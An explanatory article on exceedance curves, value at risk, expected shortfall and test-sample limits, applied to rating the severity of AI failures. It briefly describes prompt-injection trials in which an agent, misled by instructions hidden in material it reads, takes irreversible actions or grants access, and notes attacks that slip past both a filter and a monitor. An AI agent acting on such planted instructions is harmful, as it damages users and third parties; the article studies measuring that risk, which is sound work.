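# Exceedance curves and tail risk metrics for AI failures

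## Exceedance curves and how they map onto AI failures

An exceedance curve gives, for each size of loss, the probability or yearly rate of losses at least that large. Hydrologists draw such curves for floods, seismologists for ground shaking, and insurers for hurricane losses. The curve never rises from left to right, since losses of $1 billion or more cannot be more frequent than losses of $1 million or more. Its right-hand end, the tail, covers rare and severe cases. In a heavy tail, frequency drops so slowly with size that a few events can make up most of the total loss.

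Researchers and insurers have recently begun to apply the same tools to failures of AI systems, which range from a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy to a model that helps someone build a weapon. Developers usually report how often a system fails, which gives those two failures equal weight. An exceedance curve would separate them by severity. It is unclear whether anyone can draw one, because few severe AI failures are on record, researchers often rank severity without measuring it, and both the systems and their uses change within months.

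### Where the curve comes from

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) describes two ways to read an exceedance curve. An underwriter can start from a loss, say $50 million, and read off the chance of losing at least that much, which is more useful than the chance of losing exactly that amount. The underwriter can also start from a chance, say 1% a year, and read off the corresponding loss, which financiers call the value at risk. The average of the losses beyond the value at risk is the expected shortfall.

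Until the 1990s, insurers had no good way to draw the right-hand end of the exceedance curve. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018), common actuarial methods relied on five to 25 years of past catastrophe losses. If a disaster has a 1% chance of striking each year, a 25-year record has a 78% chance of containing none. As a rule of thumb, some insurers doubled the largest past loss, according to The Actuary's *Cat Modeling*.

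Property insurers had mapped the buildings they covered since the 1800s, and scientists had measured wind speeds and ground motion for as long. By the late 1980s, computers could combine the two kinds of data. Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987 to sell simulations of disasters that had not yet happened, but few insurers saw the need. On August 24, 1992, Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami. Within hours, AIR estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, while the industry's own first guesses were in the mid-single-digit billions. The final figure was about $15.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). Counts of the insurers that failed range from nine, in the Academy's history, to at least 16 over 1992 and 1993. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, published in November 1992, Clark insisted that Andrew was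 not "the Big One" and should not have surprised any insurer.

Hurricane Andrew convinced the insurance industry that catastrophe models were useful, but it was more limited evidence for them than is often claimed. AIR estimated the cost of this one storm after it struck and came within about a sixth of the actual figure. Checking whether the model gave such a storm the right yearly probability would take centuries of hurricane records.

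A catastrophe model has four parts that run in sequence:

1. The event set is a catalogue of thousands of simulated storms or earthquakes, each with a yearly rate.
2. The hazard module works out local conditions for each event, such as the peak wind speed at every insured address.
3. The vulnerability module converts those conditions into damage, as a share of each building's value. Modellers derive the conversion from engineering studies and past experience.
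4. The financial module applies deductibles, policy limits and reinsurance to find who pays what.

The model also needs exposure data, which covers the location, value and construction of the insured buildings. Exposure can change the estimated loss more than the weather does. Florida had 13.6 million people when Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992 and has more than 23 million now. Modelling firms estimate that an identical storm today would cost insurers $70 billion to $100 billion. If it struck 50 miles further north, through Miami, the cost would exceed $200 billion. Bad exposure data is dangerous because users can't detect it from the output. When an address or construction type is missing, the software usually fills in an estimate, and the Lloyd's Market Association warns that the results don't include the uncertainty this adds.

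### From a list of events to a curve

The model outputs a list of events, each with a rate and a loss, which can be turned into a curve using only addition. Suppose a system has failures at four levels of severity. Failures of severity 1 happen ten times a year, and each tenfold increase in severity makes failures ten times rarer.

| Severity of one failure | Failures a year at this severity | Failures a year at this severity or worse | Return period | Chance of at least one in a year |
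|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 years | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 9.1 years | 10.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.11 | 11 months | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 11.11 | 33 days | over 99.99% |

The third column is the exceedance curve, calculated by adding the rates in the second column from the top down. For example, failures of severity 100 or worse have a rate of 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 a year. The return period is one divided by that rate, or about nine years. The last column requires an assumption about timing, usually that failures follow a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently of each other at a steady rate. The chance of a year with no failure of severity 100 or worse is then e<sup>−0.11</sup>, or 89.6%, so the chance of at least one is 10.4%.

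Definitions of the return period vary a little. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) defines it as one divided by the yearly probability, which would make it 9.6 years here. The two definitions nearly agree for rare events but differ for frequent ones, because Homer and Li's return period can't be shorter than a year, even for something that happens every month.

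Each row of the table contributes 10 to the average yearly loss (10 × 1, 1 × 10, 0.1 × 100 and 0.01 × 1,000), for a total of 40. But 90% of the failures have severity 1. A defence that removed all of these and no others would cut the number of failures by 90% and the average loss by 25%, and leave the curve unchanged from severity 10 upward. Whether real defences against AI failures behave like this is an empirical question that cannot be answered with a success rate that counts every failure equally.

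Return periods are easy to misread. A "1 in 100 year" loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, for one peril in one region. An insurer that covers ten unrelated perils therefore has close to a 10% chance of seeing at least one peril's 100-year loss this year. Adding the 100-year losses for separate perils also doesn't give the combined 100-year loss. In an example from the Lloyd's Market Association, the 100-year loss is about 11,000 for a set of Californian earthquakes and about 12,500 for a set of US hurricanes. The two sets combined have a 100-year loss of about 13,500, far less than the sum, because the worst earthquake and the worst hurricane rarely happen in the same year. For the same reason, a company that runs two AI products would have to merge their event lists and add up the rates again to find its combined 100-year loss.

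There are two exceedance curves. The occurrence curve gives the chance that the largest single event of the year exceeds a given size, and the aggregate curve gives the chance that the year's total loss exceeds it. Homer and Li illustrate the difference with a toy record of four years: one loss of 100 in the first year, none in the second, losses of 500 and 300 in the third, and one loss of 100 in the fourth. At 500, the occurrence curve is zero because no single event exceeded that size, while the aggregate curve is 25% because one year in four, the third, had a higher total (800).

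In the table above, a single failure worse than 20 occurs in 10.4% of years, while the total passes 20 in about 48%, mostly because small failures add up. The curves meet again at 500, where both probabilities are 1.0%, since in practice only a failure of severity 1,000 can push the total past 500. The aggregate curve is therefore more useful for the operator of a chatbot that gives slightly wrong answers to millions of people, while the occurrence curve suits someone worried about a single disaster. Far enough out in a heavy tail, the choice between them hardly matters.

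Even for hurricanes, the far end of the exceedance curve is unreliable. Commercial software will estimate a loss for a return period of a million years, but the Lloyd's Market Association advises putting very little confidence in figures anywhere near that part of the curve.

### What counts as one AI failure

Insurers count one storm as one event, however many buildings it damages. AI researchers have no such convention. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) studies AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as e-mail and file storage. It counts each episode of an agent as one event and grades it by the worst action in it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) covers catastrophes from the most advanced AI systems. Its events are much larger, such as the release of a biological weapon that an AI system helped to make. It models the number of events with a Poisson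 distribution and assigns each event a random loss.

The choice of counting unit can change where a failure falls on the curve. If a faulty update to one model misleads a million users, counting by conversation adds a million mild failures at the left end, while counting as an insurer would adds one enormous failure at the right. Counting by conversation also breaks the Poisson assumption, because the million failures are not independent.

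A failure and a harm are different events too. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, adopts a formula from earlier work by Srivastava and Sah. In simplified form it reads:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

The three factors correspond roughly to the hazard, vulnerability and financial modules of a catastrophe model, and *R-BED* requires separate evidence for each. Failure rates have to come from a stated operating distribution, which describes the inputs the system will meet. Estimating the second factor requires tests of what happens after a failure, including the effect of human review and other controls. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, can show that a failure is possible, but red-teaming a model on its own gives no information about the second or third factor.

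The formula gives an average, but an exceedance curve requires the full distribution of severities. The shape of that distribution can greatly change how often severe failures occur, even when the average stays the same. *Dark Speculation* offers the exponential distribution as its simplest case for the size of a loss. The failures in the table above have an average severity of 3.6, and about one in a hundred reaches 100. Under an exponential distribution with the same average, fewer than one in a trillion would reach 100. A few dozen mild failures would be too little data to distinguish the two distributions with any confidence.

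### What to divide by

Road-safety agencies divide deaths by vehicle miles. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found no single equivalent of vehicle miles for AI, so it combines active users, messages, volume of text processed and business spending into an index of usage. Its index of incidents draws on media reports, lawsuits and the moderation figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew almost fourfold and usage grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

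The direction of that result is more certain than its size. Estimated usage growth ranges from 15-fold to 34-fold depending on which usage series is left out, and there are only three yearly data points. The incident count in the numerator is also unreliable, because it rises with press attention and falls as interest fades, and companies that spend more on detection find more violations. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting outweighs these other effects, and they do not treat the ratio as an absolute rate of failure.

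The yearly curve depends on the rate per use multiplied by the amount of use. Even if the 80% is right, the yearly number of incidents almost quadrupled by the same figures. A developer could therefore truthfully report a safer product while its insurer faced a higher curve. Florida's population took more than thirty years to grow by 72%, but AI use grows so fast that an insurer has to update its exposure data every few months.

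The ratio also leaves out severity, which Trout and colleagues see as increasing. Their examples run from the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. They interpret this as a sign that the tail is thickening. They may be right, but part of the rise would have happened anyway. With 19 times as much use, more failures are drawn from the distribution of severities, and the worst one so far tends to be more severe even if the distribution stays the same. Separating the two explanations would require severity figures per unit of use, which nobody has compiled for AI systems in general.

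### Which scale of severity

Money is the insurer's scale, and it suits lawsuits and lost contracts. For much else researchers use ranks. Owiredu-Ashley's scale has seven levels:

- L0: no harmful effect
- L1: an attempt that some control blocked
- L2: a reversible action that affects only the user
- L3: an irreversible action that affects only the user
- L4: an effect that reaches another party or shared data
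- L5: an action that gives someone new access or powers
- L6: a chain of harmful actions that grow worse step by step

An occurrence exceedance curve requires only ranked severities. Owiredu-Ashley ran GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, through office tasks in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. With no defence in place, 8% of episodes peaked at L3, 60% at L4 and 2% at L6. Adding from the most severe level down gives 2% at L5 or worse, 62% at L4 or worse and 70% at L3 or worse. These are probabilities per attacked episode, so turning them into yearly rates would require knowing how often attacks occur. The 2% figure comes from a single episode out of 50.

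Ranks cannot be added, though. Three L2 episodes do not make an L6, so a ranked scale gives no yearly total or average loss, and the aggregate curve cannot be drawn. Assigning a dollar figure to each level would make these calculations possible, but the figures would be made up. *R-BED* explicitly makes no claim that non-monetary harms can be priced.

### Two different tails

When AI researchers speak of "the tail", they can mean either the prompts most likely to produce a bad behaviour or the most harmful outcomes. The first is a tail of probability. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. The chance that a fixed prompt produces a given bad behaviour is its elicitation probability. For a rare behaviour, this probability is close to zero for nearly all the prompts that people send and much higher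 for a few, which form the tail. The second is a tail of severity, which is what insurers mean by the term.

A prompt that draws a mild insult half the time is far out in the first tail but nowhere near the second. A prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of making an agent erase a hospital's records is the reverse. Averaging one behaviour's elicitation probability over everything users send, then multiplying by the number of queries per year, gives that behaviour's yearly rate, which is a single entry in the table's second column. For example, an average probability of one in 10 million per query and a billion queries a year give 100 failures a year. Studying the first tail can therefore show how often one kind of failure will happen at scale, but it gives no information about worse kinds.

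Experiments that forecast failures from small test sets concern the first tail. They use a few hundred or a few thousand prompts to try to predict how often the worst prompt among millions will cause a failure. Directed sampling steers a model towards rare failures and then corrects for the steering. Most experiments that use it also estimate the probability of one defined failure, across many prompts or across repeated answers to the same prompt.

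Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they estimate true exceedance probabilities, measuring severity by quantities such as the number of tokens (word fragments) in a runaway answer. They draw prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they present the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, unsuited to estimating rates in actual use. The severity they measure is mostly wasted computation.

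Trials that grade each failure a defence lets through provide evidence about the tail of severity, usually conditional on an attack having taken place. Counts from deployed systems reflect real exposure, which the experiments lack, but they cover the tail only where somebody has graded the incidents and enough severe ones have happened. Expert and insurance models estimate the tail directly, in money or lives, using judgement where data on events is missing. Trout and colleagues want risk-modelling firms to write formal AI catastrophe scenarios with estimates of the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250-year loss. The hurricane modellers of 1992 could build their event sets from a century of wind measurements, but the writers of AI scenarios will have to find a substitute.

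## Theory: what value at risk and expected shortfall measure

A whole exceedance curve is hard to write into a contract or a safety target, so banks and insurers usually summarise its tail with one number, either value at risk (VaR) or expected shortfall (ES). Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe 99% VaR as the minimum loss in the worst 1% of cases and 99% ES as the expected loss in those cases. They thought it strange that financiers mostly asked for the minimum loss rather than the expected loss.

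For a random loss L and a level p, the standard definition of VaR is:

VaR<sub>p</sub>(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ p

ES is the average of VaR over every level from p up to 1:

ES<sub>p</sub>(L) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫<sub>p</sub><sup>1</sup> VaR<sub>u</sub>(L) du

With a finite list of equally likely outcomes, the integral reduces to the average of the worst 1% of losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev call ES conditional value at risk (CVaR) in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). The SHARP benchmark also uses that name and ranks language models by CVaR.

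### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent runs 10,000 test episodes. In 100 of them it fails mildly, with a loss of 1 each, and in one it fails severely, with a loss of 1,000. A content filter would prevent 90 of the mild failures. An approval step, which requires a human to confirm irreversible actions, would prevent the severe failure and ten of the mild ones.

| | No defence | Filter | Approval step |
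|---|---|---|---|
| Mild failures | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Severe failures | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean loss | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| 99% VaR | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% ES | 10.99 | 10.10 | 0.90 |
| 99.9% ES | 100.9 | 100.9 | 1.00 |

The filter cuts the number of failures by 89%, from 101 to 11. The mean loss falls by only 8%, because the filter does not remove the severe failure, which accounts for 1,000 of the original total loss of 1,100.

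The filter lowers VaR from 1 to 0 because it raises the share of episodes with no loss from 98.99% to 99.89%, and a VaR of zero requires 99%. Removing two mild failures would have changed VaR as much as removing 90 did. The approval step also lowers VaR from 1 to 0, although it removes 92% of the total loss. If the loss from the severe failure were a million instead of 1,000, no VaR in the table would change.

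The 99% ES is the average loss over the worst 100 episodes. With no defence, these are the severe failure and 99 of the mild ones, with a total loss of 1,099. With the filter, the worst 100 are the severe failure, the ten remaining mild ones and 89 episodes in which nothing went wrong, with a total loss of 1,010. The filter therefore cuts ES by 8%, from 10.99 to 10.10, while the approval step cuts it by 92%.

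When a system fails in less than 1% of episodes, the worst 1% includes harmless episodes (89 here). Its 99% ES is then exactly 100 times its mean loss (100 × 0.101), so it adds no information beyond the mean. Anyone testing a fairly reliable system therefore needs a higher confidence level. At 99.9%, ES covers only the worst ten episodes, and the filter doesn't change it. But a single episode accounts for 99% of that ES. Even if the true rate of severe failures were one in 10,000, a repeat of the test would have a 37% chance of containing none.

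The level also means something different for episodes than for years. Insurers apply 99% to a year's losses. If the agent ran a million independent episodes a year at the tested rates, it would have about 100 severe failures in an average year and about 124 in a 1-in-100 bad year. The 99% VaR of the yearly total would be roughly 134,000 without the filter and 125,000 with it, a fall of 7%, close to the fall in the mean. So yearly VaR is a reasonable guide to this agent's risk, even though VaR per episode is a bad one. But yearly VaR has the same weakness as VaR per episode for disasters that happen less than once a century.

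For smooth distributions, such as hurricane losses in dollars, ES is the average of the losses beyond VaR. People often describe ES this way in general, but Rockafellar and Uryasev show that the description is wrong when many cases have the same loss, as they do in most AI tests. In the example, the average of the losses above VaR is 1,000 with no defence and 92 with the filter, an apparent cut of 91%. If losses equal to VaR are included, the averages are 10.89 and 0.10, an apparent cut of 99%, because VaR is zero with the filter and every episode is therefore counted. The correct calculation includes only enough of the tied cases to fill the worst 1%, and gives a cut of 8%.

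*Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) applies the same averaging to the exceedance curve. Its buffered probability of exceedance at a given loss is the share of worst cases whose average loss equals that amount. With no defence, one episode in 10,000 has a loss above 100, so the ordinary exceedance probability at 100 is 0.01%. The worst 0.10% of episodes have an average loss of 100, so the buffered probability is 0.10%. If the severe failure had caused a loss of 10,000, the ordinary probability would still be 0.01%, but the buffered probability would be 1.01%.

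### Adding risks together

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: a position that can never lose money has no positive risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of $1 raises the risk by $1.
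- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR lacks only subadditivity. *Value at Risk Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* illustrates this with a loan whose chance of default is below 1%, so its 99% VaR is zero. A large enough pool of such loans will almost surely contain some defaults, so its VaR is positive.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Suppose each of two agents has a 0.8% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss.

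| | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 | $0.8 million |
| Two agents that fail independently | $1 million | $1.01 million |
| Two agents that always fail together | 0 | $1.6 million |

If the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.6%. That is above 1%, so the pair has a VaR of $1 million, although the separate VaRs add up to zero. If both agents run on the same underlying model and always fail together, the pair has a 0.8% chance of losing $2 million and its VaR is zero. The pair that fails together is therefore safer by VaR, but ES correctly ranks it as riskier. Neither pair's ES exceeds $1.6 million, the sum of the agents' separate ES figures.

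*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that ES is subadditive for every distribution with a finite expected loss. This is because in the worst 1% of outcomes for two systems combined, each system's losses can't average more than they do in that system's own worst 1%. The paper also shows that ES changes smoothly with the chosen level, whereas VaR can jump. For the undefended agent in the worked example, VaR is 1 at the 99.98% level and 1,000 at 99.995%.

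Subadditivity matters most to someone who sets limits one part at a time. Acerbi and Tasche's example is a regulator who sets a capital requirement for each branch of a bank and wants the total to be enough for the whole bank. Similarly, a regulator who capped the VaR of each AI deployment could not be sure that the sum of the caps limited the VaR of all the deployments together. A company could meet the cap by splitting one risky deployment into many small ones, each with less than a 1% chance of failure.

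Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a risk measure, and compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. That seems too strong for a developer comparing two versions of one model on the same test, where nobody needs to add up separate risks. VaR's more serious fault in that case is that it doesn't depend on how bad the losses beyond it are.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Suppose two insurers forecast the 99% ES of the same system. To find the better forecaster, we can score both against what happens and compare their average scores. This is fair only if reporting the true value gives a forecaster the best expected score. Squared error meets this condition for the mean. An absolute error that weights each unit of loss above the forecast 99 times as heavily as each unit below meets it for the 99% VaR. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if a score that meets this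 condition exists for it.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proved that ES is not elicitable. The proof uses a small counterexample, which is easier to follow with numbers filled in:

- An erratic system has a loss of 0 in 99% of cases, 2 in 0.5% and 10 in 0.5%, so its 99% ES is 6.
- A steady system has a loss of 4 in 99% of cases and 6 in 1%, so its 99% ES is also 6.

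Suppose a coin toss decides which system runs. If some score always gave honest ES forecasts the best expected score, a forecast of 6 would be best whichever system ran, and therefore also before the toss. But before the toss, the worst 1% of cases is one quarter 10s, one half 6s and one quarter 4s, which makes the correct ES 6.5, so no such score can exist.

The way around this is to score VaR and ES as a pair. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains why that might work: once VaR is fixed, ES is just a mean, and means are elicitable. In symbols, if v is the VaR, then:

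ES<sub>p</sub>(L) = v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/(1 − p)

For the undefended agent, v is 1 and the average excess above it is 999/10,000, or 0.0999. Dividing by 0.01 gives 9.99, and adding 1 gives an expected shortfall of 10.99. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) presents a family of scores for VaR and expected shortfall forecasts together. One part of each score penalises the VaR forecast alone, and the other depends on both forecasts and cannot be split into a separate term for each.

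This answers most of Gneiting's objection but has drawbacks. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that joint scores can only compare VaR and ES forecasts as pairs, so an insurer with the better ES forecast can lose because its VaR forecast was worse. There are also many valid joint scores, and Fissler and colleagues leave open which one a regulator should use.

Anyone can still test whether a single forecaster's ES figures fit the data, because that doesn't require elicitability. But in a simulation by Fissler and colleagues with 250 outcomes per run, conventional tests of this kind accepted a simplistic model even though a better-informed one was available, because they never compared the two. Fissler and colleagues suggest making banks prove that their own model beats an agreed standard. An insurer could ask the same of an AI developer, but the comparison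 could take far more data, because almost all the outcomes in an AI safety test may be zero, while a bank's trading produces a gain or a loss nearly every day.

### When the average is infinite

An average is only useful if it converges as data accumulates, and with a heavy tail it may not. The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above x is (m/x)<sup>a</sup>. Here m is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail index, which is lower for heavier tails. Norton and colleagues use the fact that losses above any threshold are also Pareto-distributed with the same index and, when a is above 1, average a/(a − 1) times the threshold. Setting the threshold at VaR then gives ES = VaR × a/(a − 1).

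| Tail index a | 99% VaR (if m = 1) | ES divided by VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 3 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 11 | 724 |
| 1 | 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.7 | 720 | infinite | infinite |

For comparison, the ES of an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, is VaR plus the mean. As the index falls from 2 to 1.1, VaR rises less than sevenfold but ES rises 36-fold, so a small error in an index near 1 causes a large error in ES. An index of 1 is not unusual; the four-level table that introduced exceedance curves follows this pattern, and its average loss is finite only because the levels stop at 1,000.

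*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates of the index for real losses, which range from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes and from 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber incidents. One analysis of banks' operational losses found an index below 1 in six of eight business lines, though only two were significantly below 1. Of these types of loss, cyber losses are probably the most similar to AI losses, and if the estimates for them are correct, their ES is infinite at every level.

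But nobody can lose more money than exists, so the true average must be finite. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that infinite-mean models still fit many datasets better, and that imposing a bound can give varying or misleading results. A calculation for an index of 0.7 supports their second point, because the bound makes ES finite but mostly determines its value. If no loss can exceed a million times the smallest one, the 99% ES is about 19,000 times the smallest loss. It rises to about 165,000 times with a bound of a billion, and about 1.3 million times with a bound of a trillion. The 99% VaR is 720 times the smallest loss in all three cases.

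The bounded-loss argument works much better when the bound is known. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million can calculate a meaningful expected shortfall for its losses on that policy, but the contract doesn't limit the harm to everyone else.

For AI, experts may have to choose the tail index themselves. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) recommends VaR and ES for workflows that include AI, such as a warehouse with robotic picking. In one of its models, the robot's picking time usually follows a distribution borrowed from older machines, but with a small probability it comes from a heavy-tailed one. Until data arrives, experts would set that probability and the tail's shape parameter, which is one divided by the tail index. A shape parameter of 0.5 gives a finite ES and 1 gives an infinite one, so an ES from such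 a model largely reflects the experts' opinion about the tail.

Heavy tails also weaken the argument for subadditivity. A very large total almost always comes from one huge loss. So someone who holds half of each of two independent risks loses more than x roughly when either risk produces a loss above 2x. Compared with holding one whole risk, this multiplies the chance of a large loss by about 2<sup>1−a</sup>, where a is the tail index. At an index of 2 the chance halves, but at 0.7 it rises by 23%. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) shows more generally that spreading holdings over independent Pareto losses with infinite means raises the tail probability. With losses this heavy, VaR is right to violate subadditivity because diversification makes large losses more likely, and ES avoids the violation only by being infinite. This weakens Acerbi and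 Tasche's claim that no sensible set of axioms could permit such violations.

### When severity is only ranked

ES, like a yearly total, needs severities that can be added, which rules out labels such as "minor, moderate, severe". Suppose the testers in the worked example had recorded the mild failures as minor and the other one as severe, then assigned numbers to the three labels. With 1, 2 and 3, the 99% ES would be 0.13 with the filter and 0.90 with the approval step, so the filter would look about seven times better. With 1, 30 and 1,000, the figures would be 10.10 and 0.90, and the approval step would look 11 times better. Both sets of numbers keep the labels in the same order, but they make different assumptions about how much worse a severe failure is. Coding the labels as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that one severe failure is exactly as bad as three minor ones.

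VaR requires only a ranking of severity levels. As Gneiting notes, a quantile keeps its meaning under any rescaling that preserves order. In Owiredu-Ashley's test of an undefended agent, the 95% VaR is L4 whatever severity values are assigned to the levels, as long as their order is kept. The worst 5% consists of 2% of all episodes, at L6, and another 3%, at L4. Averaging them to get expected shortfall requires deciding how much worse L6 is than L4.

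Exceedance curves also need only a ranking, and they can support comparisons that VaR misses. Chen and Wang describe a rule called stochastic order, under which one risk is smaller than another if its exceedance probability is no higher at any severity. The smaller risk then has a mean, VaR and ES that are no higher under any numbering that respects the ranking. The rule also works for losses with infinite means. Under this rule, the risk with the filter is smaller than the risk with no defence, because the filter cuts the probability of a minor failure or worse from 1.01% to 0.11% and leaves the probability of a severe failure at 0.01%.

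Stochastic order cannot rank two options when their curves cross. With the approval step, the probability of a minor failure or worse is 0.90%, higher than with the filter, but the probability of a severe failure falls to zero. Choosing between them doesn't require a dollar value for each kind of failure. The filter leaves ten minor failures and one severe one, while the approval step leaves 90 minor ones, so the approval step is better on both mean loss and 99% ES if a severe failure is worse than 80 minor ones. A hospital committee might agree on that comparison even if it could never agree on a dollar value for erased patient records.

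## Theory: what a limited number of tests can establish

The calculations above treated the distribution of losses as known. Testers have only a sample from it, and that sample often contains no severe failures. How much they can conclude from such a sample depends mostly on the number of tests.

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If some value of p makes that probability less than 5%, a clean record is strong evidence against it. The largest value that remains plausible solves:

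(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
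| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a developer with 3,000 clean tests can't rule out a million failures in a billion queries, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests.

The bound also matters when comparing defences. In the previous section's worked example, the approval step left no severe failures in 10,000 episodes. A fresh test with that result would be compatible with a true rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, and with a loss of 1,000 per failure, the 99% ES would be about 31, compared with 0.90 in the test and 10.99 for the agent with no defence.

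### The ultra-reliability argument

Regulators wanted critical airliner systems to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, thought this target reasonable because it still meant about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they doubted that anyone could show that software met it.

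Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too little data to estimate the rate well.

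Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating reliability from the progress of debugging. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less.

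Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't establish independence at the required level, because the joint failures are too rare to observe. Similarly, a developer whose filter and monitor each miss one attack in 1,000 can't assume that only one in a million gets past both, because an attack disguised well enough to get past the filter may also be more likely to get past the monitor.

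The part of the argument about testing time is weaker for language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas flight-control software has to run in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, could be tested to their target in 16 days. Three billion short prompts at one cent each would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford, but the same number of agent tasks at a dollar each would cost $3 billion.

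Someone also has to judge the three billion outcomes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, wrote that simulation had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. If an automated grader misses half of all failures at random, the upper bound given by the rule of three doubles. If it always misses one kind of failure, a test with no recorded failures gives no bound on that kind, however long the test runs. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

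### Adding prior evidence

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian version of the argument, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They found that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has passed n tests without a failure has a probability of n/(n + m) of passing the next m. After passing 3,000 tests, the system has a 50% chance of passing the next 3,000, a 95% chance of passing the next 158, and a three-in-a-million chance of handling the next billion queries without a failure.

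A strong prior can improve these figures, but it must be justified, usually by the record of similar products, the quality of the development process or mathematical proofs about the design. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that each of these helps somewhat, but that even all three together fall well short of the aviation target.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a later method meant to use prior evidence without overstating it. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies the method to crashes and deaths per mile.

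A simple case shows how much this can help. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any testing, that a system practically never fails, and wants to be 95% sure that its failure rate is below some limit b. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief sits just above b. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − b)<sup>n</sup>)

This reaches 95% after about 0.75/b tests, a quarter of the number given by the rule of three. For a limit of one in a billion, that is still 750 million tests. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 2.9/b tests, almost the same as with the rule of three, and one who starts at 95% needs none.

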